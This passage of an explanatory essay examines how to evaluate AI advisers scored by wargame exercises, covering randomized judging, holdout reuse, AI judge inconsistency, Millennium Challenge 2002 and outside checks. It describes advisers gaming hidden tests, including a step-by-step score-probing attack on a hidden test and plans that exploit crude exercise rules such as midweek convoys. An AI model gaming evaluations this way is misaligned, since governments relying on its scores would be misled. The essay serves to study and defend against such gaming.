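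The alternative is to let a coin decide which task earns the full rate, β, and which earns a lower rate, kβ. The worker learns the result only after doing the work. Neglecting one task now risks a bad payday, so a worker who dislikes risk will even out the two efforts. As long as the worker does some of both tasks, the difference between the efforts is

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The table applies the model to a case where one task costs 25 percent more effort than the other (λ = 1.25), the full rate is 1 and the lower rate is zero.

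| Dislike of risk (r) | Share of effort on the harder task |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.4 | none |

A worker who is indifferent to risk responds only to the average of the two possible rates, and so does only the easier task. This is a serious problem for AI advisers, because training that maximises an average score gives an adviser no reason to avoid risk. Suppose an adviser divides 100 units of effort between supplying the island and keeping the war from spreading. Supply earns 1.2 points per unit and containment earns 1, but the judges score only one of them, chosen by a coin flip. Putting everything into supply gives an expected score of 60, while an even split gives 55.

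Organisers can make the adviser risk-averse by rewarding the square root of its score. The adviser then does best with about 55 units on supply and 45 on containment. But organisers could get the same split without a coin by announcing that they will add the square roots of both scores. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated published contract could match the coin at lower cost, but defend the coin because people find it easier to understand. That defence is weaker for AI advisers, which can follow complicated scoring rules. Rating each plan by its worst exercise score would also encourage balance, and organisers could announce that rule too.

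They also prove that the coin does worse than a suitable published contract in three situations:

- The employer already knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker does not dislike risk enough.
- The employer does not value balance enough.

The first situation suggests that a government that knows what its adviser tends to neglect should simply award more marks for it. Randomized judging works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when measurement is accurate and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

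In an earlier version of their paper, they found that the employer does at least as well by choosing the weights after seeing the results. If a worker neglects a task, the employer is then more likely to reward that task. Exercise judges could likewise give more weight to whatever a plan has neglected, although this freedom would also help a judge who wanted a particular verdict.

In all these versions, the employer measures both tasks. If no exercise scores the risk of a wider war, an adviser gains nothing by reducing that risk, no matter how uncertain it is about the weights.

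### How a hidden test wears out

Every score an adviser receives tells it something about the hidden judges. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses nothing else. Imagine an adviser that answers 400 yes-or-no questions about hidden scenarios, such as whether a convoy gets through, and learns only its total score each time. It knows nothing about convoys and proceeds as follows:

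1. It submits 100 sets of random answers.
2. It keeps the sets that score above 50 percent, which will be about half of them.
3. For each question, it gives the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers is right slightly more often than chance on the hidden questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final answers will score about 61 percent on the hidden questions but 50 percent on new ones. This false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so four times as many questions would only halve it.

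People can make a hidden test unreliable by reusing it, even if they don't mean to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common procedure. The analyst had 10,000 practice cases and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule was over 63 percent accurate on the hidden cases, although no rule could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new ones.

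Blum and Hardt found little sign of this problem in a real contest, based on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. They suggest that a hidden test stays useful longer when people use it only to check whether their latest entry scores well above their previous best. An adviser whose training responds to every small change in its score does not meet that condition.

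### Rationing the feedback

Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, organisers announce a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, η, and they round the new score to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise they repeat the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1, at most about 1/η submissions can change the announced score, so even thousands of submissions reveal little.

The guarantee concerns the best submission so far, judged by its average over all exercises of the same kind. After t submissions to n hidden exercises, the probability that the announced score differs from that average by more than ε + η is at most

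exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

With a well-chosen margin, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/∛n. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(ln t / n).

The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, also needs a public set of practice exercises. The organisers compare each plan's average score on the practice exercises with its average on the hidden ones. If the gap is below a slightly random threshold, they report the practice score, so the adviser learns only that the two scores are close. If the gap is larger, they report the hidden score with random noise added and deduct one from a budget, B. They stop reporting scores when the budget runs out. The noise and the random threshold make it harder to work out the hidden results.

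The simpler version of their theorem, with its constants worked out, covers m plans. With probability 1 − β, every reported score is within τ of the plan's average over all such exercises if

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ².

For example, suppose a government wants to test 1,000 plans and be 95 percent sure that the reported scores are within 10 points on a 100-point scale. The first and third rows below use a standard inequality that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 100.

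| Method | Hidden exercises the proof requires |
|---|---|
| The adviser writes all 1,000 plans before seeing any score | 530 |
| The Ladder (covers only the best score so far) | about 43,000 |
| New exercises for every plan | 530,000 |
| Reusable holdout with a budget of 10 | about 17 million |

The reusable holdout requires fewer exercises than the third method only beyond about 32,000 plans. Its strength is that the number of exercises it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of plans. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the permitted reuse grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden cases. Under ordinary reuse, it grows only in proportion to that number, according to *The Generic Holdout*.

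The proofs require these figures, but fewer cases can be enough in practice. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation, and 10,000 hidden cases were enough to prevent the false 63 percent result. A government with ten wargames still has far fewer than any of these numbers. The shortfall grows when one developer submits several advisers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder's requirement increases in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so 50 versions submitted separately by one developer would require about 50 times as many exercises.

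Ten exercises can still support a little feedback if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points. For a plan written without any feedback, the chance that the average score is at least 15 points too high is about one in a million. Dwork and colleagues show that k pass-or-fail verdicts can multiply such a chance by at most 2^k, because they can lead the adviser to at most 2^k different plans. After ten verdicts, the chance is at most about one in a thousand. After 20, the limit is above 100 percent and therefore useless. If the adviser instead receives whole-number marks from 0 to 100, the limit becomes useless after three. Organisers with few exercises should therefore report only pass or fail, and do so rarely.

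### Luck in the choice of exercises

The Ladder and the reusable holdout both compare a plan's score with its average over all exercises of the kind the organisers sampled. The Goodhart effect has a second part that neither method touches:

score − true quality = (score − average over all such exercises) + (average over all such exercises − true quality).

Suppose the chosen blockade plan scores 80, would average 78 over every exercise of that kind, and has a true quality of 65. Limiting feedback can reduce the 2-point gap between the score and the average, but not the 13-point gap between the average and the true quality. If every exercise counts interceptions once a week, the midweek convoys would do just as well in new exercises, and both methods would correctly produce a high score.

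The theorems also assume that organisers draw each exercise independently from one fixed population. Real organisers usually write a few related exercises, and it is hard to say what population these represent.

### Judges that change their own rulings

Exercises have some unplanned randomness because a judge may rule differently on the same move the second time. In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein measured how often this happens, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. Players stated their odds of success, the adjudicator turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the original dice rolls and had AI judges rule on the same actions again, so any changed outcome came from the judging.

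Semi-rigid judges started from the rulebook's target, while free judges set their own.

| Judge | Outcomes changed on a re-run, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed on a re-run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An adviser that may resubmit failed moves can benefit when the judge changes its rulings. When Opus first judged freely, it ruled that 98 actions failed. If it changed rulings from fail to pass as often as from pass to fail, about three in ten of those actions would pass on a second ruling, compared with about one in 20 under semi-rigid rules.

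Replacing one of these judges with the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than re-running the same judge, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Keeping the judge's identity secret may therefore conceal little, at least for ordinary actions. An adviser that searches for exploits might find larger differences between the two models.

Epstein also tried a panel of four models from different developers. The panel reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. The number of passes rose only from 271 to 279, so an organiser who checked only the overall pass rate would have seen little change.

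Disagreement within the panel did not indicate which rulings were fragile. The panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1 percent of actions when its members nearly agreed and on 10.5 percent when they disagreed strongly, and the correlation between disagreement and changed outcomes was 0.02. Panel members could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Organisers who wanted to send doubtful cases to human umpires would have had no useful signal for choosing them.

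Changed rulings matter most when a conclusion depends on only a few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings across the nine games. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games changed in every re-run of a single judge. Another finding rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run and in eight games in one re-run. If the success of a blockade plan depends on a single ruling that a neighbouring country opens its ports, the government should have several judges examine that ruling separately.

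The study had no correct answers or human umpires to compare against, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. Still, semi-rigid judging lets the judge overrule an obvious exploit, which a fixed rulebook does not, and far fewer outcomes change by chance than under free judging.

### Auditing judges that nobody can see

Epstein wants anyone who uses an AI judge to publish its identity and settings, the full text of its instructions, how often it changes its rulings, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. But hidden adjudication keeps the judge's identity, settings and instructions from the adviser. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The staff who traced the night-flying error in RSAS could look inside the model, which outsiders cannot do when the rules are hidden.

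Parties other than the adviser may also want to game an exercise. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military exercise that combined real and simulated forces to test new ways of fighting. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million and reports that the opposing force defeated the simulated US battle group in ten minutes, attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means.

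The organisers restored the fleet so the live exercises could continue. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that this happened several times, with the organisers removing some of the opposing force's capabilities each time until the US side could hold its own. Anderson was on the opposing team, and Dilegge also supported the exercise. They add that the people who had developed the concepts oversaw the control team and could overrule results. The organisers had promised to include the earlier defeats in the analysis but did not, and the command never released an independent analysis. Its deputy commander then declared the concepts validated. In its own review, the command later admitted that limits on the opposing force had ended up scripting a US victory.

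One participant objected in writing immediately. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August, lists limits on the opposing force's freedom that could have affected the evaluation. The government classified it as secret and declassified it only in April 2024, so the public could not compare it with the official account for more than 21 years.

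Judging needs to stay hidden only until the adviser submits its final plan. Before play, organisers could deposit the rules, the judges' names and the method for any draw with an outside auditor, then publish them afterwards. They could base the draw on numbers that nobody controls, such as the next national lottery result, so that anyone could check it. But publication lets later advisers train on the rules, so organisers can't reuse a set of exercises after a public audit. To reuse a set, they can instead let the auditor examine everything privately, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

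The outside auditor should also receive each result as it happens. Under this rule, Joint Forces Command could still have restored its fleet to keep the live exercise going, but the auditor would have had a record of the first defeat.

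## Which outside evidence can check an exercise's verdict

An auditor can confirm that organisers followed their own rules, but not that the rules resemble a real blockade. Agreement among exercises can't confirm that resemblance either. If ten exercises all give a plan 80 points, the plan may deserve 80, or all ten may overrate it in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these possibilities, so testers need an outside check that covers enough cases to be informative.

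### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Take any amount h, add it to a plan's true quality, and subtract it from the plan's error in every exercise:

score = quality + error

score = (quality + h) + (error − h)

The same scores could come from plans that are better or worse than they look, by amounts that differ from plan to plan, as long as those amounts average zero over all plans. For example, suppose a tenth of the plans send convoys in midweek. Those plans may be as good as they look, or they may be 27 points worse and all the other plans 3 points better. Both accounts fit every score from every exercise, so testers can't tell which is right from any average, vote or measure of disagreement they calculate from the scores.

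Closer agreement among exercises can even accompany a larger error in their average score. Suppose the error in each of ten exercises has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, a plan's ten scores typically differ from their average by about 9.5 points, and the average is typically wrong by 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the scores typically differ from their average by only 3 points, but the average is typically wrong by 9.5. A government that saw only the scores would probably trust the correlated set more.

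The only alternative to outside evidence is to assume something about how the errors arise. A method called CARE assumes that the judges' shared biases follow a particular statistical structure. When Afrin and Shihab used it to combine five judges of mathematics answers, it did no better than a plain average.

### Two imperfect checks

Random error in a single outside check looks like error that all the exercises share. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two checks, subtract each one's estimate of quality from the exercise score, and multiply the two gaps:

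gap 1 = exercise error − error of check 1

gap 2 = exercise error − error of check 2

average of (gap 1 × gap 2) = variance of the exercise error

The last line holds if all the errors average zero and the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the exercise's error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, using one noisy check gave estimates as high as 1.626, while using two gave about 0.62 at every noise level.

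If the checks make the same mistakes as the exercises, the method understates the exercises' error, which is more dangerous than overstating it. Suppose the average of ten exercises has an error variance of 100, and 80 of that comes from ignoring the risk of a wider war. If both checks ignore that risk too, the shared error cancels out of the gap between the average and each check, and the estimated variance is only 20. The government would then think the typical error was 4.5 points when it was 10.

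Afrin and Shihab also turn the estimated variance into a certificate, a limit on how much the winning candidate's score can overstate its quality. The certificate adds one margin for the small number of test cases and another for rare, very large errors. They tried it on school mathematics problems, with the answer key and a separate reward model as the two checks. All 855 versions they calculated from 80 pairs of answers were valid but uninformative, because every limit was as large as the scoring scale allowed. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the margin for having only 80 pairs was 0.61. Reducing that margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

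Even knowing the exact variance would not have produced a useful limit for the best of 32 answers. A variance of 0.017 could mean that about one answer in 240 has the scale's largest possible error, and a search through 32 answers would have a 13 percent chance of including one. Testers need much less evidence if they assume that errors follow a bell curve. If each check is as noisy as the exercises, about 500 cases would then be enough to estimate the variance with a standard error of 10 percent. But a few very large exploits would violate the bell-curve assumption.

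Testers also have to find two checks that track quality at all. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of their panels. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, which are more like strategic advice. Two good checks should agree at least a little, so at least one was probably a poor guide to the open-ended answers.

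### What could serve as a check

The table lists six candidates. The numbers of cases are rough estimates.

| Check | What it measures | Errors it may share with the exercises | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical crises | What followed from decisions people really made | Lessons that designers drew from the same crises | Dozens |
| Short-term forecasts | Whether beliefs about coming events are right | Few, since events settle the answer | Hundreds a year |
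| Expert review | Whether a plan or an opponent seems realistic | Those of umpires with similar training | Dozens |
| Human teams | Whether the adviser chooses as people do | Common human blind spots | Dozens of teams |
| Detailed simulation | What a plan achieves under finer rules | Mistakes in shared data and models | Thousands or more |
| Field exercises | Whether people and equipment can carry out the plan | Restricted opponents, no real danger | A few a year |

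### History and forecasts

Testers can use a past crisis by giving the adviser the facts as they stood on a certain day and asking what the other side did next, but they can't learn how a plan that nobody tried would have turned out. The adviser may also know the outcome from its training data. Removing the names may not help, because an adviser that reads about a besieged Mediterranean island in 1942 will probably recognise Malta. The safest cases are crises that began after the adviser's training data ends, but there are few of these, and each stops being usable once developers train newer models on accounts of it.

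Forecasts avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer yet. The adviser gives probabilities for events over the next few weeks, and the testers later compare them with what happened, so the result doesn't depend on an umpire's opinion. If events the adviser rates at 80 percent happen 65 percent of the time, the testers need about 60 independent forecasts at that rating to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

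Most such forecasts test the adviser's beliefs about the world, not the plan it recommends. A forecast of how the enemy would respond to escorted convoys can be checked only if the government sends them. An adviser could also forecast well and still recommend a plan that exploits the exercises. Forecasts are therefore most useful for testing a plan's premises, such as how many crews will sail next month at a given rate of pay.

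### Experts and human teams

Expert review is easy to arrange, but its results are hard to verify. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged how realistically the AI had played.

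Reviewers recognised much of the AI's behaviour as Russia. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. But the reviewers found this Russia too logical and well organised. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, and its operations never suffered from corruption or poor communication. Wolfe suggests this was partly because the organisers' instructions penalised escalation.

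The reviewers also caught plain mistakes. The AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

Anyone can confirm those two mistakes by looking up the facts. Whether the real Russia would have been less logical is a matter of opinion, and reviewers differed widely on some points. Wolfe acknowledges that the reviewers were a substitute for real Russian officials and that checking an AI opponent's accuracy is inherently difficult. If an exercise's umpires share the reviewers' picture of Russia, expert review will repeat any mistake in it. A government would get more from experts by asking them to check particular claims, such as how quickly a port could unload a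 convoy, than by asking whether a whole plan seems sound.

Comparisons with human teams measure how closely an adviser's choices resemble people's, not how good they are. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, simulate teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels, and a count of matching actions gives opening fire no more weight than increasing arms production. The designers had also made sure that no action was best, so a difference between the AI and the experts could not show which was right.

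*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with teams of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of 63 first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33 percent of 45 second-round decisions. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

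As Solopova and colleagues point out, agreement with people does not show that a decision is strategically good. Low agreement is a good sign if the adviser has found a better plan than the humans did. Human teams may be more useful as opponents. The government could give them command of the blockading navy and let them attack the winning plan with any move they can think of, including moves the exercises left out.

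### Detailed simulations and field exercises

A more detailed simulation can expose exploits that depend on a crude rule. For example, one that tracked ships hour by hour would expose the midweek convoys. *IFPV* (2026) uses language models to write operational plans, then tests them in a simulation that represents movement, weapon ranges, random hits and damage. The simulated opponent reacts as the plan unfolds.

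A simulation that tracks each soldier can still leave out important parts of combat. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a tool for small-unit leaders, uses a simulation in which soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or call for indirect fire such as artillery. Its developers acknowledge that these gaps can change the outcome, but still expect the simulation to help estimate movement times and casualties.

*SCEPTER*, a programme at the US military's research agency DARPA, uses both kinds of model. It searches for plans in simplified models that run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, then tests a few of the best in detailed simulators. People also review those plans, though DARPA notes that they can validate only a limited number. Comparing the two kinds of model can reveal errors that the simplification introduced. But if both derive from the same expert-informed models, a mistake such as the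 RSAS rule about night flying could appear in both. The Traveller designers' separate mathematical model likewise missed Eurisko's loopholes.

Field exercises use real ships and crews, so they can reveal problems that nobody put into a model, such as a port whose cranes are too small for the cargo. However, they are expensive, the crews don't face live missiles, and organisers may restrict the opposing force, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

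### Two checks on the midweek convoys

Suppose the blockade has already begun, and the winning plan scores 80 by sending all its convoys midweek. All ten exercises count interceptions weekly, and so imply that the enemy will stop only about 2 percent of midweek sailings.

The government could first test this by asking the organisers of each exercise to forecast how many merchant ships the enemy will stop on each day of the next four weeks. If all ten predict that it will stop almost none in midweek, and it then stops 30 of the 100 ships that sail on those days, a month of real events will have revealed an error that all ten exercises shared.

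In a field exercise, the government sends 36 merchant ships along a similar route elsewhere. Friendly submarines and aircraft play the blockading navy and intercept nine of the ships, or 25 percent. The two results are consistent, since chance alone could easily shift the first by 5 percentage points and the second by 7.

The weaknesses of these checks have little to do with each other or with how the exercises count interceptions. The 100 merchant ships may have sailed without escorts, which would make them easier to stop than convoys, and friendly submarine crews may hunt differently from the enemy's. Together, the checks suggest that the enemy would stop about 29 percent of midweek sailings. Rescoring the plan at that rate might lower its score from 80 points to, say, 68.

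To estimate the exercises' errors more generally, the government could repeat both checks for day and night crossings, fast and slow ships, and different escorts, then multiply the gaps as in Afrin and Shihab's method. But neither check covers the risk of a wider war. The government can't stage nuclear escalation as a field exercise, and a few forecasts about it would reveal little because it is so rare. Outside evidence is scarcest for rare events, and the worst exploits may involve harms that almost never occur.

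### Treating one simulation as reality

Testers could measure the size of shared errors by treating one detailed simulation as reality:

1. Choose a detailed simulation of a blockade, including its politics, shipping markets and logistics. A plan's result in it counts as the plan's true quality.
2. Recruit ten teams from different professions, such as naval officers, insurers, diplomats and game designers. Give them the kind of documents and past results that real designers have, but not the simulation's code.
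3. Have each team build its own simpler game, without contact with the others.
4. Let an adviser optimise plans against one game, three games and all ten, with searches of 100, 10,000 and a million plans.
5. Play the winning plans in the detailed simulation, and subtract each plan's result there from its exercise score, using a common scale.

In the experiment with generated games described earlier, the testers chose which rules to leave out. Here the teams would choose, so the omissions should be more like those of real wargame designers.

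The case for varied exercises would be stronger if the Goodhart effect were much smaller with ten games than with one and grew slowly with longer searches. If ten games were hardly better than one and longer searches produced plans that did worse in the detailed simulation, the results would support the critics. If results improved up to some number of plans and then declined, testers could check whether a plan drawn at random from the top 1 percent does better than the top scorer from a long search.

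Poker researchers have done something similar with two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ possible states, too many for the programs of the time to solve. Developers treated similar hands as identical, solved that simpler game and used the resulting strategy in the full one. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives a practical way to calculate how much a strategy would lose in the full game to a perfect opponent.

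They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. Four programs in a 2010 competition lost fewer than 10 per hand to the top-ranked program, so they looked about as strong as it was. But against a perfect opponent, they would have lost 135 to 399, and the top-ranked program would have lost 300. The developers of the program that would have lost 399 had accepted some of this risk to win more from weak opponents.

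As optimisation continued, a strategy's worst-case loss in the full game fell quickly at first, then slowly rose, while the strategy kept improving in the simplified game. Searches against reward models produce a similar reversal. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) remedied this in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* by training the simplified strategy against an opponent who could use the full game. This produced the least exploitable strategy then reported for limit hold'em. Exercise organisers could similarly let the blockading navy use every move in the detailed simulation while the adviser's side plays the simpler game.

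More detailed versions of hold'em generally led to smaller losses in the full game, but *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) notes that a finer version of a game can sometimes produce a worse strategy. A deliberately wrong score can also help. In the 2011 work, paying the winner 4 percent extra in the simplified game cut the worst-case loss in the full game from 267 to 261, possibly because one distortion partly offset another. Game researchers still use this kind of test. *Abstraction Agent* (2026), for example, solves simplified games and calculates exactly how exploitable the resulting strategies are in the originals.

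The poker work differs from the proposed test in two important ways. The developers knew the full rules and mostly simplified by grouping similar hands, whereas wargame designers leave out whole parts of a conflict, sometimes without realising it. The poker researchers also did not choose strategies by their average score across games from several teams. No published study appears to have run the full test on strategic exercises. At the prices CSIS gives for analytical wargames, ten games would cost between a few million and tens of millions of dollars. Testers would also need to repeat the test with several detailed simulations, because a single one could happen to suit or mislead the teams.

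The test would make exercises look too safe if the simulation's builders and the ten teams all overlooked the same thing, such as crews refusing to sail. It could also make exercises look worse than they are, because the teams would know their artificial world only from the documents they received, while real designers can draw on centuries of naval history. To study shared oversights, testers could ask outsiders to add events to the detailed simulation that none of the teams would expect, such as sabotage of the gas terminal, and measure how much worse the winning plans then perform.
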